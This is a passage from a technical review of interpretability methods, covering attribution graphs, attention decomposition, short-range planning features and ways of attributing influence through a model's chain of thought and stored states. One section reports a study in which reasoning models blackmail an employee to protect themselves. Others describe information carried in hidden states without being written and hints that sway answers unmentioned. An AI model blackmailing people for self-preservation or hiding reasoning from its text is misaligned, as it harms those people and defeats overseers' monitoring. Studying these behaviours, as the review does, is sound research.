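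In a small example, the residual stream has two dimensions and there is no normalisation. A "rhymes with grab it" feature at the line break has activation 4 and decoder vector $(1,0)$. A "say rabbit" feature at "starving" has encoder vector $(0,2)$, and two attention heads connect the positions.

- Head 1 has an attention weight of 0.5 on the line break and turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$. It contributes $4 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 4.0$.
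- Head 2 has a weight of 0.25 and turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,-0.4)$. It contributes $4 \times 0.25 \times (-0.8) = -0.8$.

The edge from the rhyme feature to "say rabbit" is 3.2. Suppose that a feature for "starving" contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes −0.7, so the total input is 4.0. Suppose also that $f$ sets inputs below 1 to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, so "say rabbit" has an activation of 4.0. Removing the rhyme feature would leave an input of 0.8, below the threshold, so the activation would fall by 4.0 rather than 3.2.

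A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the inputs of each node to sum to 1, which gives 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13 in the example. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, then

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence of each node on every other over routes of all lengths. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This removes roughly nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges. Like attention rollout, it sums products of shares over routes. The shares have no signs, so two routes that cancel each other both count as influential.

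### Checking a graph against the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so any conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph for this prompt links each of the last three words to features for that word's first letter. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for one word in the original model, the features for its first letter weakened, as predicted.

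Part of this agreement is close to guaranteed because the experiments also freeze the attention patterns, so a change to the source reaches a directly connected target through the same weights that define the edge. Testing whether effects continue over several steps is more informative. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first on the second. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies compounded over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues also usually chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect, and often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output. These tests are good evidence that a group of features matters and in which direction,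 but weak evidence for the size of any one edge.

### Why the head attended there

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph omits any effect a feature has by changing them, and these tests can't reveal that omission. Suppose the line break in the example also has an "end of line" feature that raises head 1's attention to that position, but both heads map the feature to zero. Its edge to "say rabbit" is then zero. If removing the feature lowered head 1's attention weight from 0.5 to 0.05, the rhyme signal carried by that head would fall from 4.0 to 0.4, and "say rabbit" would switch off. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar division of roles between end-of-line and rhyme features when Qwen-3 models completed couplets.

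For some prompts, the omitted part is the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

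Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of what is missing. If SAEs have split the states at both positions into features with activations $a$ and directions $v$, the attention score splits into pairs:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{f,g} a_f^{(i)} a_g^{(j)}\; v_f^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K v_g \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}.$$

In the example, a "near the end of a line" feature might have activation 2 at "starving", and the "end of line" feature might have activation 3 at the line break. If the product between their directions is 0.5, they add $2\times3\times0.5 = 3$ to the score. Losing those 3 points would lower a weight of 0.5 to about 0.05.

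It is also necessary to know which heads carry an edge. Between features many layers apart, the number of possible sequences of heads grows exponentially. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features after every layer, so that an edge can pass through only one attention layer. The share of head $h$ in an edge is then

$$a_s a_t\, A^{h}_{ij}\; v_t^{\top} W_O^{h} W_V^{h} v_s ,$$

where $j$ and $i$ are the positions of the source and target. The drawback is that these SAEs don't replace the MLPs, so edges through an MLP go back to being gradient estimates, which may hold only close to that particular prompt.

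This method separates the "Sally" example into two steps. Some heads carry "Aunt" to the first "Sally", because first-name features there match title features on "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads then attend to names, particularly those of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" for 3 to 10% of heads, leaving the values intact, and the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads, presumably because the others could no longer compensate. In the multiple-choice question, heads attended to an option marked by "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the answer.

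The analysis also found an unexpected mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked questions such as whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". There was no clear sign that the model first worked out the banana's colour and then compared it with the stated one. The features at "banana" gave little indication of the answer. That information was mostly in which heads attended, which a graph with frozen attention leaves out.

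The gap is still only partly closed, because the decomposition explains attention scores but not attention weights. A score of 3 at the line break gives a weight of 0.95 if the only other position has a score of 0, but 0.05 if that position has a score of 6. Kamath and colleagues can list the pairs behind every score, including the negative ones, but they still look for important inhibitory effects by hand. They also omit the effect of position, which matters when the text mentions two aunts. Because of error terms, they couldn't trace how the model came to mark 1945 as correct.

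Other researchers replace or alter the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces each layer's heads with many more, simpler ones, only a few of which are active at any position. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs with such units for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the feature pairs behind each unit's attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 to attend more sparsely, so that accounting for 90% of an edge takes 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. The resulting explanation is simpler, but it applies to the retrained model rather than the original GPT-2.

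### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder graphs to look for short-range planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their main task, the model is given one solved example and then a prompt like "Someone who handles financial records is". It should continue with "an" because the word after that should be "accountant".

In a typical graph for the 14B model, the description activates "accountant" features at "is". These activate features for saying "an", which raise the probability of "an". The information about financial records has to move to "is" from earlier positions, but the step from "accountant" to "an" can happen entirely at "is". Frozen attention is therefore less of a problem here than in the "Sally" example.

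| Task | Example, with the expected continuation | Recall of the less common form | Effect of changing the planning features |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an (458 prompts) | Someone who handles financial records is → *an* (accountant) | "an": 0 up to 1.7B, rising through 4B and 8B to over 0.8 at 14B | Almost only on "an" prompts |
| is/are (360 prompts) | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there → *is* (1) | "is": mostly failure below 8B, perfect from 8B | Only on "is" prompts |
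| el/la (411 prompts) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es → *el* (pulpo) | "la": improves with size but never exceeds 0.6 | Little |

Hanna and Ameisen selected features active at the last prompt token that either raised the probability of the coming noun or had that noun in at least five of their ten most activating texts. They set these features to zero on prompts where the model had chosen the right article, and multiplied their activations by five on prompts where it had failed. Zeroing lowered the probability of the correct article and boosting raised it sharply, both almost exclusively on "an" prompts. Boosting worked in the 4B and 8B models too, so these models can use the features even though they often choose the wrong article. When these two models failed on an "an" prompt, far fewer such features were active than when they succeeded. Zeroing randomly chosen features occasionally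 did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help.

There is almost no effect on "a" prompts, which is consistent with "a" being the default. All the models already get most of these prompts right. A model needs information about the noun only when it has to override the default, so a correct "a" is not evidence of planning. Because there are 353 "a" prompts and only 105 "an" prompts, averaging over all of them would make the planning features look much less important than they are on "an" prompts.

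An "accountant" feature might also make "an" more likely without any reasoning about articles, if its decoder vector pointed towards that token. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all the others, so that only direct effects could reach the output. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them made the result worse as often as better. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, such as those for saying "an".

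Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, so writing "an" would just be starting that unit. The is/are task makes this less plausible, since "is 1 dog" is hardly a fixed phrase. The task also shows that inability to do arithmetic isn't why small models fail. If the prompt supplies the wrong verb, they still give the correct number and write "there are 1 dog".

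These experiments measure how the planned noun's features affect the article before it, which is the backward half of planning. To test the forward half, whether those features cause the model to write the noun later, Hanna and Ameisen boosted them while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. This doesn't show that the "accountant" features at "is" cause the model to write "accountant" later with the original prompt, because once the model has written "an", it could work out the noun again from the description.

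Random features are also a fairly weak control, and swapping in the features of a different noun is a stricter test. Hanna and Ameisen did this with ten Chinese sentences in which the noun determines the measure word before it, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". The swap produced the other noun's measure word in 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. Direct effects alone produced it about half as often, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. In the Spanish task, the models had few planning features to change, and some of those represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Evidently, a model that plans for one kind of agreement doesn't necessarily plan for another.

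### Deciding when to break a line

In all these tasks the experimenter knew which word to look for, but Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a task where the relevant quantities were less obvious. Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text wrapped to a fixed width and put the line breaks in the right places. In one prompt with 50-character lines, the current line ends with "called" and is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten more characters including the space, but only eight remain, so the model predicts a line break.

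Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without features, and made little progress. They hadn't distinguished the number of characters in the current line from the width of the lines, so they trained some probes to detect a mixture of the two. They didn't expect the model to represent the width only at the line-break tokens. They also started with probes for a single direction, whereas the model represents each count along a curve in several dimensions.

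The attribution graph contained separate features for the current character count, the width of the previous line, the characters remaining and the next word, all leading to features that predict a line break. The features still needed a lot of interpretation. Dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and their roles became clear only when Gurnee and colleagues measured them on text they had wrapped to known widths between 15 and 150 characters.

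The model compares the current line's character count with the line width across token positions, but a graph with frozen attention shows only that information from the previous line break reaches the current token. Decomposing the attention scores revealed why it does. The strongest pair was a key feature for "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" and a query feature for "35–50 characters so far". These heads attend to the line break when the count is slightly below the width. Several such heads respond at different distances from the limit, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

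The curve makes this comparison possible. If the model stored each count as a single number, an attention score could only multiply count by width, and the product would keep rising without a peak where the two match. With a curve, the head's query and key matrices can rotate one set of counts so that each lines up with a slightly larger width. A linear probe still predicts the character count after layer 1 very well ($R^2 = 0.985$), so the count is readable, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model stores and uses it as a single number.

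Interventions worked once the right quantities had been identified. Removing the six-dimensional space that contains most of the character-count curve hurt predictions substantially only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the state at the last two tokens, in three early layers, with the average state for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test that involved changing only the prompt. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", a marker used in lists of code changes. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line's length, drew their attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried, most left a line break as the most likely token, and the few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code.

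Here "aluminum" has a role similar to that of "accountant" in the article task. In the graph, a "say aluminum" feature is one of the two strongest inputs to the feature that predicts the line break, so the model appears to break the line because of a word it will write afterwards. But the interventions on this prompt changed the character counts and not the word, so the evidence for this step comes mainly from the graph.

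## Influence that passes through the model's own generated text

The graph for "aluminum." explains a single next token and takes the text before it as given. That becomes a problem when the model wrote most of that text itself. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. A number in the prompt might shape only the first line of the reasoning, and the answer might then rely on that line without the model attending to the number again.

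Suppose the prompt is "Sam buys 3 boxes of 4 apples. He eats 2. How many are left?" and the model answers in three sentences. An attribution method gives them these direct scores, scaled so that each row adds up to 1.

| Generated sentence | "3 boxes of 4 apples" | "He eats 2" | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Sam starts with 12 apples." | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 2. "12 − 2 = 10." | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
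| 3. "So 10 are left." | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The boxes have a direct score of zero on the final sentence. If we deleted them from the prompt and kept the working, the model could still copy the 10. But if the prompt had said 5 boxes, the model would have written 20, then 18, then 18 again. Multiplying the scores along the only route from the boxes to the answer gives a total influence of 1 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. "He eats 2" reaches the answer both directly and through sentence 2, so its total influence is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.46. Anyone who looked only at the prompt's direct scores would credit the answer entirely to "He eats 2".

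### Propagating scores through the generated tokens

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this calculation for whole outputs with a method they call CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). Its attribution graphs are quite different from those of Ameisen and colleagues because the nodes are tokens of the prompt and the output rather than features inside the model. The experiments group these tokens into sentences.

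Let $T_{ij}$ be the score that any existing attribution method gives to token $j$ for its influence on generated token $i$. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik},0)}, \qquad Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1} .$$

The rows of $A$ for prompt tokens are zero. This is the same sum over routes that Ameisen and colleagues use to prune their graphs, so $Y_{ij}$ is the total influence of $j$ on $i$. To explain several output tokens at once, CAGE adds their rows of $Y$. (Walker and Ewetz also print a formula for a single token that covers routes with at most one intermediate step. It would still give the boxes a score of zero, because their route has two.)

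The rescaling makes the prompt's total influence on every generated token 1. A sentence the model would have written after almost any prompt therefore looks as dependent on the prompt as one that copies a number from it. Setting negative scores to zero discards the influence of any sentence that made the output less likely. Multiplying scores also assumes that sentence 2 depends on the same information in sentence 1 that came from the prompt. If sentence 2 depended only on the word "apples", changing the number of boxes would not affect it, but the product would still be positive.

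Walker and Ewetz defend the rescaling with an ablation on 100 questions. When the scores came from deleting sentences, removing either constraint made the results clearly worse, and without the rescaling some values exploded. With scores based on attention and gradients, the constraints made little difference, and on Qwen 3 8B the results were marginally better without the rescaling.

The main experiments used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. In the Facts dataset, the prompt lists nine claims from Wikipedia and the output repeats three of them. Math consists of multi-step word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and MorehopQA requires the model to combine facts from a longer text. For five base methods, Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with adding up the prompt's direct scores.

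The metric on Math was the fraction of relevant prompt sentences whose score fell between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40% and a maximum of 134%. A second test replaced prompt sentences one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, but the average gains were smaller, 11% on Facts and MorehopQA and 16% on Math. This test only measures the probability of text the model has already written. The model doesn't write a new solution from the altered prompt, which is how the boxes would have their effect.

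### Resampling from a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) let the model write new solutions. They studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer reasoning model, on ten difficult problems from the MATH dataset that it solved 25 to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight types, such as planning, computation and uncertainty management (which includes backtracking).

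To measure the importance of sentence $S_i$, they cut the trace just before it and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence $T_i$ and ends in an answer. They kept only those in which $T_i$ differed in meaning from $S_i$, as judged by the similarity of the two sentences' embeddings, and compared the resulting answers with those from 100 continuations that kept $S_i$:

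$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(\text{answer} \mid S_i)\,\big].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they move apart.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20, from five digits at four bits each, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, 19, rises sharply there. Earlier work often measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model and forcing it to answer at once. That method misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

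The two methods also rank sentence types differently. Computation sentences change the answer most when answers are forced, while planning and uncertainty management sentences do under resampling, where computation and recalled facts matter less. This makes sense if a computation follows almost inevitably from the plan before it. However, computation sentences seldom had alternatives with a different meaning, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the resampling estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten of the 100 continuations contain such an alternative.

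### Receiver heads and blocked attention

Resampling an average trace takes about 14,000 continuations, so a measure that needs less compute would be useful. For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention between every pair of sentences, then scored each sentence by how much attention it received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread this attention widely, but some, which they call *receiver heads*, concentrate it on a few sentences. They identified these heads by the high kurtosis of their scores (a measure of how extreme the largest values are). A head's kurtosis on half the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half. Sentence scores from pairs of the 16 strongest receiver heads correlated at 0.60, though randomly chosen heads already reached 0.45.

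Removing 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered its accuracy from 64% to 28% when the researchers chose the strongest receiver heads, and to 37% when they chose other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads removed, the accuracies were 49% and 53%, too close to distinguish. The strongest receiver heads seem to matter more than the others, but the difference shows only when more than a quarter of all heads are removed, and by then accuracy has fallen sharply with either choice.

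A third measure keeps the text fixed and applies attention knockout to one sentence, in every layer and head and for every later token. The effect on a later sentence is the average change in its next-token distributions. Bogdan and colleagues describe this as the direct effect of one sentence on another. It is somewhat broader than a direct effect as defined in earlier sections, because the knockout also blocks influence that passes through the internal states of the sentences in between. The measure leaves out any influence through changes to the later words.

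The three measures agree only weakly about individual sentences. The mean rank correlations were:

- 0.20 between resampling and blocked attention, for the effect of one sentence on another (0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart)
- 0.22 between resampling and receiver-head scores, for a sentence's average effect on distant later sentences
- 0.19 between blocked attention and receiver-head scores, for the same average effect

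Some disagreement is inevitable, because resampling is noisy and also captures influence that passes through newly generated words. The correlations were positive in nearly all the traces, but a high receiver-head score is still weak evidence that resampling that particular sentence would change what follows. The two measures agree more about types of sentence. Planning and uncertainty management score highly on both. Self-checking sentences are an exception, because they receive a lot of attention but have little effect on the answer.

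### Replications and criticisms

Bogdan and colleagues repeated part of the study on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Resampling again gave higher scores to planning and uncertainty management sentences, and receiver heads again attended more to the same sentence types as before. However, receiver heads were no longer more common in late layers, and the reasoning model no longer concentrated its attention more than the base model did. They also acknowledge in *Thought Anchors* that a sentence's position affects its receiver-head score.

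*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used receiver heads to score sentences generated by a 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family and found that many of the highest-scoring sentences were planning or self-reflective. This replicates the attention pattern but adds no evidence that those sentences cause what follows, because the scores again came from attention alone.

The blocked-attention scores have been less successful at identifying how reasoning steps depend on one another. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) used them on Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B to predict which earlier steps a given step builds on, as labeled in an annotated dataset of reasoning traces. The scores did no better than choosing the most recent steps, on either competition mathematics or science questions. A manual check of 30 very high-scoring links that the annotations lacked suggested that annotation errors didn't explain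 the result. A step can evidently affect the probability of a later step's words without being one of its premises, so the scores may still measure influence accurately.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose deleting sentences from the text instead. Their method, AttriCoT, fits a linear model of how the presence of each earlier sentence affects the average log-probability of each later one. By default it deletes one sentence at a time, so the fit is exact and each coefficient is the drop in a later sentence's average log-probability when an earlier sentence is deleted. One forward pass per sentence gives its effect on every later sentence, whereas AT2 scored reasoning steps only for their influence on the final response.

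To compare methods, Wei and colleagues deleted the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured the total drop in log-probability. On grade-school mathematics, AttriCoT scored 3 to 19% higher than the better version of the blocked-attention method, depending on the model. It also scored higher on three of the other four datasets, but the methods nearly tied on logic puzzles. The test suits AttriCoT particularly well because AttriCoT also scores sentences by the drop in log-probability after deletion. Asking a language model to rank the sentences did much worse than either method, even when that model had written the trace.

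### Sentences that come back

A model may restate a removed idea a few sentences later, and replacing the original sentence then appears to have no effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep resampling until the idea stays away. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and calculate its importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

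They applied this to a scenario in which a model can protect itself by threatening to reveal an employee's affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and their absence hardly changed the outcome (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The ordinary importance measure had shown little difference between these types of sentence.

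The result for self-preservation is informative because a model could easily blackmail someone without mentioning its own survival. The result for plans is less informative because a trace that never mentions threatening the employee is unlikely to end in a threat, so selecting such traces is nearly the same as selecting traces that don't end in one.

Macar and colleagues also compared ways of inserting a sentence, such as one expressing ethical doubts. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other traces had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model itself produced at the insertion point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Judging by the text immediately after the insertion, the model ignored 11% of its own sentences and 25 to 28% of the others. These results are a reason for caution about methods that delete sentences or block attention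 to them, since both give the model a context it would rarely produce.

### Separating the words from the stored states

Sentence 13 can change the answer through its visible words or through the internal states that the model stored while writing them. The words would have the same effect on a model that read them for the first time. The stored states may also contain information from earlier text that the words don't express. Later positions attend only to the stored states, so "the influence of the words" has to mean the influence that would remain if the model recomputed those states from the visible text alone.

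| Experiment | Words after the source | Stored states | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample from a sentence | New | New | Words and states together |
| Block attention to a sentence | Same | Recomputed without access to the sentence | Everything that later positions read from the sentence |
| Move the text to a prompt without the source | Same, up to the cut | Recomputed without the source | The words alone |
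| Keep the text and replace the states | Same, at first | Computed in a different context | The states alone |

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the last kind. The researchers trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The system then deletes the block's stored states but keeps the summary's, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block. In the test, Qwen3-8B wrote each summary as usual, and the researchers then recomputed the summary's states from the prompt and the summaries alone. The summary text was unchanged, but accuracy on 30 competition problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

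The states clearly matter here, but part of the drop may come from a mismatch with training. The model was trained on summaries whose states were computed with access to the block, so recomputed states might impair its performance even if they contained all the necessary information.

Kontonis and colleagues also hid a random five-digit passcode in one block. The summary's words had no connection with the passcode, but a probe on the summary's states identified each digit 65% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model, where chance is 10%. The probe's accuracy was 27% on the next summary, written after the block was gone, and 10% on the summary before the block, as expected. The passcode was useless for solving the problem, and there was no sign that the model used it, even though the probe could read it from the states.

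*Thinking Outside the Box* asks models for the hidden information to test directly whether they use it. The experiments gave five models a secret code followed by filler text, while the cache kept only the latest 512 positions. In one version, the code was still the first token in this window, but the phrase identifying it as the secret had dropped out. Models chose the right code from four options 95.8% of the time when they kept their original states, compared with 40.2% when they recomputed the states from the same 512 tokens.

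When the code's own states were also gone, the results varied by model, with chance at 25%: 100% for Muse Glimmer 30B, 97% for Mistral 7B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 47% and 32% for two small Qwen models. In at least the first three, the states of later words must have carried the code, although none of those words mentioned it. The text came from the prompt rather than from the models, but the cache stores prompt text and generated text in the same way. *Thinking Outside the Box* notes that the experiments don't identify which states carried the code.

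*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) comes closer to that. It studies which number a model picks when any would do. Editing the model's state just before the answer changed its choice from 17 to 15. Both numbers start with 1, so the edit can't affect the second digit through the emitted token, only through the keys and values the model stored in layers 30 to 35 at the edited position. The experiment swapped these between the edited and unedited runs, supplied the same 1, and let the model continue.

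Swapping all the entries must swap the answers, because nothing else differs, so the partial swaps are more informative. Restoring any one of three subsets of the original entries was enough to bring back 17, but no single subset of edited entries was enough to produce 15. This matches the earlier case in which two positions were both needed.

The timing of an intervention also matters. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) distinguishes blocking attention to stored positions from changing what is stored there. If the block begins late, states computed before it may already contain information from the blocked text. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this problem by blocking attention to a sentence from the first token after it.

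In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) instead patch the states of the reasoning itself. They keep the written reasoning but replace the states at its positions, one layer at a time, with states from a run without reasoning. They measure how far the log-probability of the answer drops, subtract the drop from patching equally many positions elsewhere, and divide the difference by the sum of the two drops. On 20 yes-or-no questions, this score, averaged over layers, ranged from 0 in Qwen3-4B to 0.12 in a Phi model.

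A score near zero might suggest that the model ignores its written reasoning, but there are other explanations. Later positions may have read the reasoning in lower layers, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues themselves point out. The score is also zero whenever patching the other positions does equal damage, however large that damage is. (In addition, the results for two different models are identical in every column, including the number of layers, so there may be an error in the data.)

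*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) takes the hidden state at a single token of a reasoning trace and inserts it at the last position of a prompt that asks for the answer directly. According to a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), this can produce the correct answer without any of the written steps, even when the original run, which had the same state, ended in a wrong answer.

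The opposite test keeps the words and discards the states. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first $i$ sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model complete it 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The model had recomputed all its states without the hint, so the effect could only have come through the copied words.

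The size of this effect is harder to interpret. Macar and colleagues chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and a trace that argues for option B will make B more likely whether or not a hint prompted it. Comparing them with unhinted traces that also end in B would help to isolate the hint's contribution. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, address this with a mediation analysis on several models, swapping in the reasoning text that a hint had altered while keeping the input the same. They too found that hints the text never mentions can affect the answer partly through that text. (Whether the model had settled on its answer before writing the reasoning is a separate question.)

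None of these experiments shows how much of the influence of a thought anchor such as sentence 13 passes through its words and how much through its internal states. A researcher could test this by keeping the sentence's words, recomputing its states with the earlier sentences hidden, and comparing the continuations with those from the original states. If just as many continuations reached the right answer, 19 bits, the written proposal to convert to decimal would be enough to explain the turn towards that answer.

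## Why early positions hold information about later tokens

In the passcode experiment, a probe could read digits from a summary's stored states even though the model had no use for them. Probes can also read information about text that the model hasn't written yet. Researchers have often taken this as evidence of planning, but there are less interesting explanations. Choosing among the possible explanations, including planning, requires some knowledge of how training shaped the states, because probing a finished model can't show why a position computes what it does.

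### How far ahead probes can read

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer open model, to predict the second, third and fourth tokens after it. Their simplest methods were linear maps from the state to the later token. Their most accurate method copied the state into the last position of an unrelated prompt and ran GPT-J from there. They trained that prompt's embeddings to bring out the state's information about later tokens. For the second token, this method's prediction matched GPT-J's own later prediction more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which uses only how often one token follows another.

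The comparison somewhat overstates how much information the hidden state holds about later tokens. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Their prompt method also supplies the tokens in between. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", it receives "New" before it has to produce "York", and GPT-J's own weights help predict "York". The linear maps use only the hidden state, and they beat the bigram baseline by a smaller margin. Accuracy also rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%.

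In general text, probes can predict specific tokens only a short distance ahead. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on text from the Pile, a large public collection, as a control for their probes at the line break of couplets. Accuracy fell with every extra token of distance. At eight tokens ahead, it overlapped with a baseline that uses only token frequency, in every layer of all three models.

Broader properties of the coming text are readable from much further away. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small neural networks on the states at the end of a prompt to predict properties of the whole response. They tested eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The properties were:

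- the response's length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal the model would add to a story
- which option it would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the true values, and the other probes beat random guessing. Probes trained on one dataset also beat the baseline on another, for example when trained on grade-school mathematics and tested on harder problems. Random guessing is a weak baseline because the wording of a mathematics problem gives a lot of information about how many steps it will take. A probe could therefore succeed even if the state represented only the problem's difficulty. A probe on the prompt's text alone, perhaps using another model's embeddings, would have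 been a stricter comparison. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information they found influences the response.

They also found that probe accuracy for the animal and for correctness dipped in the middle of a response and recovered towards the end. They interpret this as an initial plan, then a more local phase, then growing clarity. But they trained these probes on states at the end of the prompt and applied them unchanged to states in the response, so the dip could mean that the same information takes a different form in the middle of the response.

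Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover the next paragraph from the state at the blank line before it, in text written by Llama 3.2 3B. One decoder was a linear map, trained on the model's own output, from the state to a vector that a separate network can turn into text. The other needed no training. It placed the states from all layers into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and let the copy write. Pochinkov and colleagues compared the results with the real paragraph by the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

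| Source of the text | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| States placed in an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear decoder | 0.55 |
| Model rewriting the paragraph from the full context | 0.82 |

The state at the break therefore holds about as much information about the paragraph as five of its tokens. The linear decoder was good at identifying the subject. Its output was in a related field or closer 76% of the time, compared with 51% for a model given the paragraph's first ten tokens. It matched details moderately well in only 3% of cases, compared with 15% for the copied states. An attempt to decode an outline of the whole response from the end of the prompt recovered the general subject and little else.

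Paragraphs in the same text usually share a topic, so a state that represents only the current topic would do better than the empty prompt. Pochinkov and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment on Gemma 2 9B by using consecutive paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. When they copied states from before the paragraph break, the resulting text had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. The average was 0.48 for the state at the break and 0.65 for states after it. The new topic became readable at the first position where it helps to predict the next token.

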